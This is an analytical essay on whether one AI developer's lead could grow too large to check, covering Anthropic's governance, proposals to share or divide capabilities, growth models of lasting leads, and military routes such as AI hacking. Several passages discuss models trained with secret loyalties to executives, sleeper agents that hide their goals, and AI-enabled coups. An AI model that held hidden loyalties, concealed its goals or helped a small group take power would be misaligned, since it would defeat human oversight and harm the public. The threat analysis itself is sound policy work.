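On paper, then, the Trust could remove Amodei through the board, as he said in June, but it is less clear how easily it could do so. Shortly before the filing, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described a board of seven seats, four of them for the Trust to fill, with one of those four vacant. The Trust's directors therefore held three of the six occupied seats. Dario and Daniela Amodei held two of the other three, and the chief executive could break a tie. The Trust could have given its directors a majority by filling the vacant seat.

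The arrangement can also change. The Trust's power has no end date, but Lichtenberg notes that it can be amended. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. The founders lose their special vote once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days, and Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic after enough of them leave. He thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The trustees choose their own successors, and the agreement that governs them was not public when loops wrote.

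Suppose Anthropic had an insurmountable lead and Amodei wanted to use it against the government's wishes. The Trust could try to dismiss him, and it would probably succeed if the founders disagreed among themselves or the employees backed the trustees. If the founders and employees united behind him, nobody else inside the company could stop him. Outside shareholders couldn't either, and no public official has a vote. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) fairly points out that this insulation from outside shareholders could also protect long-term research from investors who want quick returns, though it does so by concentrating authority in a small group.

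Anthropic's conduct is mixed evidence. It made some sacrifice when it held back Mythos Preview and when it refused the Pentagon's terms, but slowing down would be a far greater one. In September, PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quoted Amodei as saying he believed an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for competitors to agree to "third-party evaluators"* (2026) reported that he also called on competitors to accept outside evaluators. But by Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic is willing to act alone in accepting evaluators but not in slowing down. It told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it got AI to improve AI.

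The company's finances also put pressure on it not to pause. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, more than three times the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says the company has on hand. A company with a long lead would be under less pressure to keep going, because it could pause without being overtaken. It would also be the company outsiders were least able to force to pause.

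### Who could judge the leader

Private ownership under law works only if regulators understand what they are regulating. Ball observes that regulators in complicated fields know less than the firms they oversee and find it hard not to defer to them. He adds that governing frontier AI will require using it, but government agencies are usually slow to adopt new technology and Congress often underfunds them. His example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips. Its computer systems are outdated and it has too little money, despite support from both parties.

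An insurmountable lead would make this much worse. When several developers are close together, a regulator can hire people from one to examine another, or use one company's model to look for flaws in a rival's. If one developer is two years ahead, its own staff may be the only people who understand its systems, and its own models may be the only tools good enough to test them. Officials could still block a release, but they would have to rely on the company for much of the information and advice behind that decision.

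Governments can hire good people. Ball, who is sceptical of central regulators, accepts that by most accounts the British and American AI safety institutes hired capable staff. He would still prefer several competing private certifiers, authorised by the government. They could pay more, adopt new tools faster and draw on philanthropic money. Developers would choose whether to join, and those that did would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. That protection might attract most of the industry, but a developer strong enough to defy the state would have little need of it, so membership would have to be compulsory in this case.

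A better reply is to give the regulator the same tools as the company. Amodei proposes that anyone facing adverse action by the government should have AI at least as capable as the government is allowed to use against them. The same principle applies equally well to a regulator facing a developer. A law could require a developer to give its regulator every new model, with enough computing power to run it, on the day its own staff start using it. The regulator would not need to know how to build such a model, because checking a claim is often easier than making the discovery behind it. The law could also put the burden of proof on the developer, requiring it to keep a model switched off until it had shown the model to be safe.

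The weakness is that the regulator would be using the company's own model to examine the company's model, and would have to trust that its copy was complete and honest. Public ownership would not solve this, because the government would depend on the same engineers to explain what they had built. It could give them orders, but these would be of limited use if it couldn't tell whether the engineers had followed them. A defender of private ownership should therefore care most about the company's lead over its regulator. Even a long lead over commercial rivals may be tolerable if officials get each model when the company does, but if they see it only on release, the company's models could become too advanced for them to understand even while its nearest rival was just a few months behind.

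## The case against any single holder

A regulator that got each new model on the day the developer's staff did would end the developer's exclusive access to it. Some researchers want to go much further, because they fear any one party having the strongest AI to itself and don't think it helps much if that party is a government. *AI-enabled power grabs*, published by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that a person or group who alone controlled the strongest AI might gain power over everyone else. On this view, nationalising the leading developer would replace one sole holder with another, and the remedy is to stop anyone from getting far ahead or, failing that, to divide the lead.

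### Several suppliers and shared capabilities

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give the most detailed version of this view in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies how societies might cope with very advanced AI. They argue that AI that beats the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking could let a very small group seize even an established democracy, because the plotters would no longer need soldiers and officials to cooperate. Company executives, heads of state and generals could all attempt such a takeover. They stress that the AI would have to be far more capable than the models of April 2025, when they wrote.

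Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems, above all military ones, from several independent providers. If one provider has secretly built its systems to obey its own chief executive, which Forethought calls a secret loyalty, the other providers' systems could still resist. Having several contractors isn't enough, because five drone makers might all use models from the same laboratory, which could then corrupt every drone. Different laboratories must therefore supply the AI that designs and pilots the weapons. The United States was a long way from this in February 2026, when Claude was the only frontier model on the military's classified networks. The suppliers also have to be about equally good, because if one is well ahead, buying from several means sending part of the force into battle with worse software.

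Davidson and his co-authors also want developers to share dangerous capabilities with several independent parties, chosen according to the danger. Military research capabilities should not be available to the public, and several government bodies should oversee them. Hacking tools should go first to the people who secure critical systems and later to others, roughly the order Anthropic followed with Project Glasswing. Employees and outside auditors should have the models that can do AI research, because otherwise nobody could catch an executive planting secret loyalties in the next model. Nearly everyone should have access to strategic advice. All this assumes that the recipients are independent of one another. Two agencies that answer to the same president are effectively one holder if the president is the threat, so it matters that Forethought would include the legislature too.

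Their third recommendation is to avoid merging AI development into one central project unless other risks make that necessary. Nobody outside such a project would know as much about planting or finding secret loyalties, and its own audits would be unreliable because the AI systems doing them might have secret loyalties too. Without competitors, the project would have less reason to sell its best models. Every ministry and military unit would also depend on the same software, with the same flaws. If a government centralises anyway, they prefer a partnership with private companies to nationalisation, and want courts, legislators and ideally allied countries to oversee the project.

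They admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. They place some hope in contracts that let both the company and the government veto dangerous uses. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic suggests that a company's veto is weaker when the government has several suppliers. A government with five suppliers depends less on any one of them, but it can also pick the one that objects least. Anthropic could refuse, but the Pentagon had a new agreement with OpenAI almost immediately.

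### One Western project or several

Forethought's earlier research note on artificial general intelligence (AGI), *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), weighs up centralisation in more detail.

Forethought thinks Western developers may gain little extra time for safety from joining a single project, although ending the race between them is its obvious attraction. Teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation could slow companies down even if they stayed separate. Competition also does some good, because rivals look for faults in each other's systems and try to seem more responsible.

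A single project might also lengthen the West's lead over China by pooling Western computing power. The West could then go slowly through the most dangerous stage, between AI that matches humans and AI that far surpasses them. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and a large bureaucracy might lose the time gained. A government that had justified the project as a race against China would also find it politically hard to pause.

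The security argument is similarly mixed. A single project would have fewer systems to break into and more money to defend them, but it would be a more valuable target. Forethought suspects that centralising would do more to keep models from less capable thieves than from China, which is highly capable and would have even more reason to try to steal them.

These benefits are uncertain, and Forethought argues that the harm from concentrating power in a single project is more predictable. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and the rest of the world would have worse access to advanced AI. The project would also grow closer to the government, partly because it would not have to compete with other developers for the president's attention. Rules could require it to sell access widely, but without competitors it would not need to do so to survive, so wide access would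 last only as long as the rules did. Forethought has found no convincing account of what would stop a central project from ignoring the checks on it once it became enormously powerful.

Forethought concludes that centralising AI development is probably bad on balance, but that nobody should be very confident either way. The conclusion depends partly on its estimate of a less than 10% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend. Someone who put that chance at 50% might accept a greater risk of dictatorship in return for a slower and more careful project. Forethought also thinks that the number of projects matters less than how well people design and govern them. One compromise would limit a central project to safety testing and the first, most expensive stage of training. The project would have to share models close to its best with several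 companies, which would adapt them and sell access.

If development stays with separate companies, Forethought suggests limiting the lead by requiring the leader to sell rivals the weights (the files that make up a model) of any model trained with a tenth as much effective computing as its best one. Effective computing counts better algorithms as well as more chips. If the leader's effective computing grew tenfold a year, its rivals could stay about a year behind, but if AI-run research raised that to tenfold a month, they could stay a month behind. The limit therefore allows a shorter lead when progress is faster and each month matters more. However, only the leader knows how much its algorithms have improved, so it would in effect be reporting its own lead. Each sale also creates another copy of the weights that could be stolen.

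### Cotra's two rules

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, fears that if one company is a few months ahead when AI takes over AI research, it could soon leave everyone else far behind. People might then have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". She discusses keeping several companies level with one another, but doubts anyone could arrange this precisely, and a tighter race would leave less time for safety. In 2026 she proposed two rules instead.

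The first would require a company to sell any model it uses itself to any buyer. Customers, rivals and the state could then have the same AI as the company's staff, however far ahead the company was. This would close the gap Amodei's plan leaves for internal models.

A third party would have to verify compliance, as Cotra's newsletter acknowledges, and would first need to find out which models the company was running. Counting busy chips would help. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that responds late may be doing undeclared work. But the verifier learns only that the chip is busy, so a company could pass by running a secret model and declaring the work as customer service. The verifier would also need records of who used which model, and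 probably an employee willing to say when those records were false.

The verifier would then have to check that customers could buy the same model. Forethought recommends taking a digital fingerprint of each model, a short code calculated from its files, to detect tampering. Comparing fingerprints could also show whether the model on sale was the one used internally, but not whether customers got it on similar terms. A company might run ten million copies for itself and sell the public slow access at a very high price, so the rule would also need to cover price, speed and quantity.

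Even if compliance were perfectly verified, Cotra's rule would let criminals and hostile states buy dangerous models. Anthropic would have had to offer Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill to everyone or stop using the model internally. Stopping might be the rule's best effect, because a company could not build a successor with a model that was too dangerous to sell. But staff have to run a model to test it, and a company could describe a lot of work as testing.

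Cotra's second rule would require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Companies would also need internal controls that make it difficult for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train a model to do otherwise. A company could keep its lead, but its AI would refuse to help it break the law.

To check compliance with this rule, a verifier would have to examine the training data and code, test whether the model refused illegal orders given in the chief executive's name, and establish who could alter the model afterwards. Forethought recommends that different teams handle different stages of development, that several people review all the code, and that security hold against even the most senior insiders. These controls would be hard to maintain because technical staff often retrain models for research, and any retraining could produce a copy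 that ignores the rules. Good behaviour in tests wouldn't prove that a model is safe either, since researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they can act on them.

A law-abiding model could still help prepare a coup, because much of the preparation might be legal. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company trains AI engineers to follow any legal instruction, and they would obey an order to put secret loyalties into the next model. The law may also be unclear when the model has to act. A court took almost six months to rule that the Pentagon had retaliated unlawfully against Anthropic. If the model accepted the government's interpretation in such cases, the government would control it, and there would again be a single holder.

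### A project that several countries govern

Countries could also build the strongest AI together, so that none of them had it alone. Belfield proposes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out the largest training runs at heavily guarded sites. Countries would join partly to get advanced chips. Many steps in making these chips involve only one to three companies in the world, so the partners could plausibly control who gets them. Belfield thinks such a project could be more legitimate, and less prone to misuse, than one led by a technology company or a single state.

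He also says the institutions he describes may take years or decades to build, and a company could gain a decisive lead in that time. His plan assumes that progress will keep depending on huge amounts of computing power. If better algorithms made frontier AI much cheaper to train, control of the chips would be a weaker reason to join the partnership, and an outside developer could overtake it.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a plain-English draft of a treaty. In a Forethought podcast interview about the series that includes the paper, Hadshar discussed a model based on Intelsat, the international consortium founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. It would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than a weapon or a science project. Members would have a practical reason to stay, because they would get a service they needed, but voting rules would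 be harder to settle. The United States would be unlikely to join a body that could outvote it on its own defence, and without that power the body would offer US allies little.

If the data centres were in the United States, a president could expel the partners and keep the models, regardless of the votes. Britain was shut out in a similar way after helping to build the atomic bomb. The Quebec Agreement of 1943 had given it a say over the bomb's use, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that cut it off from American nuclear secrets. Keeping full copies of the models in several countries would protect the partners better, but would also create more places to steal them from.

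### Prohibition

A ban on superintelligent AI would rule out a sole holder, because nobody would be allowed to have it. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported on bills to ban it in the United States and Britain. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September 2026, but it has not become law. Sanders had earlier wanted the government to own half of each large AI company. By September, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, he thought that society should not let the companies keep making systems they could not control.

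*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would ban any system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. It would also ban any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". This second definition comes unusually close to setting a legal line at superiority, the point where a private developer could defeat the state. But it depends on what the AI can do, not on who is ahead, so five evenly matched companies could all cross the line at the same time.

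The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence wrote safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would then have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment. A person who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

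Most of the bill's practical effect would come from a list of six "precursor" traits, among them the ability to deceive humans or to help design biological weapons. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of these traits, even internally. The first trait is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. The sponsors have said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so the bill might outlaw models that companies already use. Reason treats this as a flaw, and the wording is loose, since a precursor is anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. But a ban meant to prevent a lead has to take effect early. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against AI that builds better AI, which would restrict fewer of today's products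 and still cover the process most likely to give one developer a lead that others couldn't close.

A poorly enforced ban could be worse than no ban. If everyone else obeyed, a secret project would face no competition and might become the sole holder that the ban's supporters fear. A military exemption would give the government a similar advantage. Roll Call notes that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek one, but that same week President Trump attacked a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

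### What more holders cost

Dividing the lead puts powerful AI into more hands. Whether this makes people safer depends on whether one bad holder could do the damage alone. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder has a 5% chance of turning bad, independently of the others. With three holders, the chance that at least one turns bad is about 14%, but the chance that all three do is one in 8,000. If one holder attempted a coup, the other two might prevent it, so three holders are much safer than one against that threat. But three are nearly three times as dangerous as one when the threat is an engineered virus, because the others could not call it back after its release.

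This is a good reason to decide separately for each capability, as Forethought does, and to stop well short of giving everyone access to everything. Having a few holders instead of one provides most of the protection against a coup, and expanding access to millions mostly adds people who might misuse the technology. Cotra's first rule goes too far, at least for models that could help someone make a pathogen.

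The calculation overstates the benefit of dispersal, though, because the holders would not be independent. A president could pressure every American company at once. Cotra also warns in her newsletter that developers will probably train their AI systems in broadly similar ways. If the systems running the American and Chinese militaries were both badly misaligned, they might cooperate against both governments, in which case having more than one system would give no protection.

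Racing makes matters worse because companies that fear one another may test less, and one careless developer is enough to lose control of an AI. With more developers, more of them could cause an accident, and each would be somewhat more likely to. Forethought suggests requiring every developer to get a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. That could slow them all without giving anyone a monopoly, if the body could detect cheating. The case for dispersal is fairly strong if it means a few developers under one regulator, with tight limits on biological capabilities, but weak if it means unrestricted competition.

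### When the lead already exists

While developers have similar capabilities, competition mostly keeps those capabilities dispersed, with little need for state intervention. Forethought relies on similarly capable AI systems from different projects to monitor one another, and says this will not be possible if one project has a large lead. A second supplier would then have only inferior systems to offer, so the state would have to make the leader share its capabilities.

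Forcing the leader to share its model would not fully replace having several independent developers, because every copy would still come from one company. Any secret loyalty trained into the model would be present in every copy, and no rival would have AI good enough to detect it. The leader could also cut off customers who used the model through its servers at any time. To guard against both risks, outsiders would need the model's files, the chips to run them, and an audit done while they could still understand the leader's methods.

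The state can also force a developer to share its lead only while the developer is too weak to resist. After that, the company can ignore an order to share as easily as an order to stop. People who want to divide the lead need to act earlier than those who want to take over the company, because for them the danger begins when the second-best developer's AI can no longer check the best developer's. Nobody knows how many months of lead that would take. Forethought says only that the safeguards must be in place by the time AI can meaningfully help with a coup. If governments act too late, the lead will have a single holder for a while whatever they do, and the argument against all single holders does little to help them choose between the company, the state and a joint project.

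## Whether one developer's lead can become insurmountable

The top companies have stayed within a few months of one another for about two years. If AI improves faster, however, the leading company can pull further ahead in ability even while its lead in months stays the same, because each month brings more improvement.

### How months become ability

If a follower makes the same progress as the leader L months later, and ability doubles every d months, the leader's ability is 2^(L/d) times the follower's. With a lag of six months and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the ratio is about 3.2. That doubling time is about what the evaluation group METR found in November 2026 for the length of task that models can complete. If ability began doubling every month and the lag stayed at six months, the ratio would rise to 64 after six months at the new pace.

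These ratios compare time horizons (the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes in half of its attempts), and they don't directly measure power. A horizon 64 times as long may give the leader little advantage if the follower can split a long job into short ones, or if both companies are waiting for a factory. A small ratio can also matter a lot. If breaking into a certain network takes a skilled human 20 hours, a ratio of only three can decide the outcome, since a model with a 30-hour horizon will usually succeed and one with a 10-hour horizon will usually fail.

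The jump from 3.2 to 64 also depends on the lag staying at six months while the doubling time shrinks. If the lag shrank in proportion, to about 1.7 months, the ratio would still be 3.2.

So far both companies have moved at the same pace. If they don't, the ratio between them changes over time:

R(t) = R0 × 2^(t(1/dL − 1/dF))

Here R0 is the ratio at the start, t is the number of months elapsed, and dL and dF are the doubling times of the leader and the follower. If the leader doubles its ability every three months and the follower every four, a ratio of 1.5 becomes 3 in a year. At the start, the follower needs a little over two months to reach the leader's current level, and a year later it needs more than six. If the doubling times were swapped, the follower would catch up in seven months.

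People usually measure a lag by how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. At the end of that year, that lag would be 4.8 months, but the follower would need 6.3 months to reach the point the leader had reached, because it is slower. When the leader is accelerating, the usual measure understates how far behind the follower is.

### Cotra's runaway leader

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra fears that one developer's lead could grow too large for rivals to close. Her reasoning starts from the first formula, by which the same lead in time becomes a much larger lead in ability once AI greatly speeds up AI research. She thinks there is a good chance that a lead of a few months would grow out of reach in this way.

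If the company had trained its AI to obey its chief executive, a government that depended on that AI for protection would in effect be relying on double agents. The company might instead sell nothing and use its AI to develop weapons. Cotra finds it plausible that these weapons could threaten the US military.

She says that all this depends on how fast AI improves at that stage, and the arithmetic supports this. A three-month lead gives a ratio of 1.8 at today's doubling time, 8 if ability doubles monthly, and 64 only if it doubles every two weeks. At less extreme speeds, the leader would also have to improve faster than its rivals. It might well do so for a while, because it would be the first to have the better AI researchers.

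### Kokotajlo's argument and his mistake

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued that a runaway leader was possible even without a sudden jump in AI ability. He assumed, following Paul Christiano, that the arrival of advanced AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but happen 10 to 100 times faster.

He then looked at how much of an advantage a technological lead had given since the Industrial Revolution. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after the arrival of iron-hulled steamships. He thought the Germany of 1939, sent back to 1910, could probably have beaten the whole world. He concluded that a 30-year lead would have been enough for world domination on several occasions. If history runs 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead is between three years and about four months. Technology companies often have leads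 of that length, so he estimated at least a 30% chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

No country gained an insurmountable lead during the Industrial Revolution, although England passed laws to keep its inventions at home. Kokotajlo explained this by arguing that a whole economy leaks far more than one company does, and added that spies and leakers would not become 10 to 100 times faster just because research did. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb.

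He later withdrew the argument. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he wrote that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 60 secrets and its rival discovers ten new ideas a month, so the rival is six months behind. If research speeds up tenfold for everyone, the rival can rediscover those 60 secrets in 18 days. To stay six months ahead, the leader would need 600 secrets.

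Whether the leading developer can build an insurmountable lead depends on where its progress comes from. If every company keeps all its discoveries to itself, the lag in months stays constant, like the time between two cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart and accelerate in the same way. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, its rivals share most of its acceleration, and its lead in months shrinks sharply. Keeping a three-year lead through such a period of acceleration would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

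The correction also applies to Cotra's argument, because a lag that shrinks as fast as the doubling time leaves the ratio unchanged. But it does not refute her, because the 90% was only an example and the tailwind weakens if companies stop publishing and do most of their research with internal models. Kokotajlo still thought that a corporation with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive strategic advantage.

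### An economic model of lasting leads

The most formal treatment comes from RAND, an American research organisation. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Tobias Sytsma (2026) modelled two competing economies, a leader and a follower, to find when a temporary head start grows on its own until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

He tracks three gaps between the leader and the follower: how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it. On its own, each gap may close as the follower copies and invests. But the gaps also reinforce one another. Wider use generates experience that improves the technology, better technology encourages wider use, and the extra income pays for more hardware.

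When hardware is plentiful, the outcome depends on four numbers: the yearly rates at which the technology gap and the usage gap fade (a and b), how strongly use improves technology (β), and how strongly technology increases use (ρ). The follower catches up if a × b is greater than β × ρ, and falls further behind if it is smaller. In one of Sytsma's examples, both gaps fade at 20% a year and β and ρ are both 0.9. The leader pulls away because a × b is 0.04 and β × ρ is 0.81. In another, both gaps fade at 25% a year and the feedbacks are very weak, so a × b is about 0.06, β × ρ is about 0.005, and the lead disappears.

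Sytsma finds three ways a lead can become lasting. The first is the loop between use and learning. The second arises when hardware is scarce, because the leader can spend its higher income on chips and data centres that the follower cannot afford. The third is an intelligence explosion, in which better AI speeds up AI research so much that the technology gap grows by itself (a becomes negative).

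He ran 4,000 simulations with head starts of 3 to 24 months. The follower caught up in only 20% to 24% of them. The length of the head start barely changed that share and mainly affected how far the leader and follower diverged. Where investment responded quickly, the share of runs in which the leader ended up with 100 times the follower's income within 20 years rose from 46% with a 3-month head start to 62% with a 24-month one. About 96% of these extreme cases involved an intelligence explosion.

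Sytsma drew each number at random from a wide range, so these percentages are not probabilities. Because nobody has measured the feedbacks, he let β and ρ vary from zero to one. With the range he chose for the technology gap, the gap was self-reinforcing in five-eighths of the runs before anything else happened. He also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and stays under control, and that the strength of each feedback never changes. He notes that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, some of the gaps that grow without limit would instead become very large but finite.

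A company is also a poor fit for the model's leading economy because its staff, customers and electricity supply are inside a country whose government can tax it or cut it off. The intelligence explosion is the part of the model that best applies to a company, since it could happen inside one laboratory, but it is also the hardest to reverse. Sytsma tested a follower that waited until the leader had five times its income, then imposed severe restrictions on the leader's chips, investment and learning. This prevented the 100-fold gap in 93% of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% with one.

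### How followers catch up

Imitation has so far done much to prevent lasting leads. According to SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, the gap widens and narrows in cycles. One laboratory makes an advance, such as models that reason before they answer, and sells it widely. The others then work out how it was done and build their own versions. Distillation, in which a company trains its model on a stronger model's answers, speeds this up. But rivals cannot distil a model they cannot use, so a developer that kept its best system internal would remove one of their best ways of catching up.

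A leading company that stops publishing its methods can still read what others publish and download their open-weight models (models whose files anyone may copy and run). But a company that keeps its own models secret gives up revenue from customers. In 2019, Kokotajlo pointed out that DeepMind was losing around a billion dollars a year and its parent company kept covering the losses. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Few investors could support spending at that rate for years without customers, although a company can sell a weaker model and keep its best one for research.

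Researchers who change jobs take what they know with them. Kokotajlo lists defections among the things that shorten a lead, but he also expects the best-known project to attract talent and investment more easily. Staff movement will probably matter less as AI does more of the research, because an engineer who resigns can explain a method to a new employer but can't bring the thousands of AI agents that developed it.

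Rivals also have their own computing power. Anthropic's spending on it is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, but OpenAI spent more in 2025, so Anthropic has been catching up. Chinese developers spend much less. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Yet in October 2026 Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was only six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. Spending ten times as much on computing has evidently not produced a long lead, at least while competitors can study the models that the bigger spender sells.

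Researchers also have to run experiments, which take time and chips no matter how capable the AI designing them is. Suppose experiments take up half the time of a research project and AI makes the rest ten times faster. The project still takes 55% as long as before. If the leader's doubling time fell in the same proportion, it would drop from 3.6 months to about two. If no rival shared even this modest speed-up, the ratio between leader and follower would grow more than sixfold in a year. If rivals got the same speed-up six months later, the ratio would grow about 2.6-fold and then stop growing. Limits on experiments therefore slow the growth of a lead but don't prevent it from becoming insurmountable, and how long the leader has the speed-up to itself matters as much as the size of the speed-up.

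The trailing companies could also pool their research. Kokotajlo doubted this would be easy, because he thought AI progress depended on a few talented people talking face to face. He also pointed out that a successful alliance might itself gain a decisive lead.

### The gaps in 2026

The leading companies score very close together on public tests. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index of general ability. In May 2026 OpenAI's best model on sale scored 159.4, Google's 156.6 and Anthropic's 156.2, and the margins of error overlapped. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses the Arena leaderboard, where people vote on which of two models answers better. In March Anthropic was first and OpenAI fourth, 22 rating points behind, so voters would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's about 53% of the time. Preference votes are weak evidence of ability in hacking or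 weapons research, but Anthropic and OpenAI also found weaknesses in cryptography within months of each other.

Governments can download open-weight models, so as long as these models keep up, no company's lead over the state can be much larger than its lead over them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists lags of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026 for general ability, and a longer lag for hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute found a similar range for hacking and found that the gap was shrinking, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

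| What was compared | When | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, general ability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 3 index points, or roughly a month and a half |
| Open-weight and closed models, general ability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, hacking (The Decoder) | Summer 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 |
| Open-weight and closed models, hacking (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

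The measured size of a lead depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models* found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for a test they have seen. A new release can also change the rankings quickly. In July 2026 the Chinese company MoonshotAI announced Kimi K3, and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that within a day one independent index ranked it third in the world.

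These lags are good evidence that no developer selling its best work has a long lead, but they are much weaker evidence about a developer that keeps its best work internal.

### When a lead would pass the point of recovery

A lead could become insurmountable only if the leader had a source of faster progress that its rivals lacked, most plausibly an internal model that did AI research better than theirs. But more than one company shows signs of faster progress. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had been doubling roughly every month. If both companies speed up together, the ratio between them grows only if the lag in months does not shrink.

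The leader would then have to keep its secrets from being leaked, stolen or independently rediscovered, and most of its progress would have to come from its own work. It would also need enough chips to test what its AI proposed, and enough money to continue without selling its best model. Its research could not run into steeply diminishing returns, because rivals would have time to catch up if its progress stalled.

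Even then, the company would have to use its lead before the follower caught up. If the follower's ability doubles every four months, a threefold lead lasts a little over six months. That is long enough if the company can turn its advantage into a usable hacking capability in two months. A company that needed two years to build a drone force would have to start 64 times ahead, or keep widening its lead while it built the force.

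Unlike a commercial rival, the state can also close the gap by seizing the leader's model or cutting power to its data centre. Sytsma's results suggest that officials would have to act before the gap looked alarming, because even severe restrictions usually come too late once research accelerates itself.

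## How an AI lead could become military power

If a developer leads its rivals by only a few months, the military value of that lead depends largely on how quickly it can turn better AI into military power. It can do this in four main ways, each of which requires something besides the AI.

| Route | What the developer also needs | Highest level it could plausibly reach |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Networks whose owners have not fixed the flaws it knows about | Resistance |
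| Taking over autonomous forces | A military that has already replaced many of its soldiers | Superiority |
| Building its own weapons | Factories, materials and enough time without interference | Superiority |
| Supplying the military | A government with no adequate second supplier | Dependence, or resistance if the government cannot compel the supplier |

### Hacking

An AI lead would probably become military power soonest in hacking, because hacking needs no factories. Paul Scharre led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. According to Rodriguez, who interviewed him in October 2025, Scharre expects AI to spread fastest in cyberwarfare because logistics slow physical war and AI already operates in computer networks.

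Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented example. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it found thousands of previously unknown flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic reported these flaws and the maintainers fixed them. If Anthropic had kept them secret, it would have known ways to break into much of the world's software that the developers of that software didn't know about.

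An attacker who gets into one machine still has to work through the rest of the network. Britain's AI Security Institute tested whether AI models could do this on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, about 20 hours' work for a human expert. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to capture the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a later version succeeded in 6 of 10.

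By December, OpenAI's models had passed a harder test. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models captured it in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

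Thesis9 also lists three reasons for caution: a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, no security team was watching the network, and the institute had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking. The missing security team matters a lot, because military networks have staff who watch for intruders. The missing safeguards matter much less here, because a developer's own executives could remove the safeguards that stop customers from misusing the public version.

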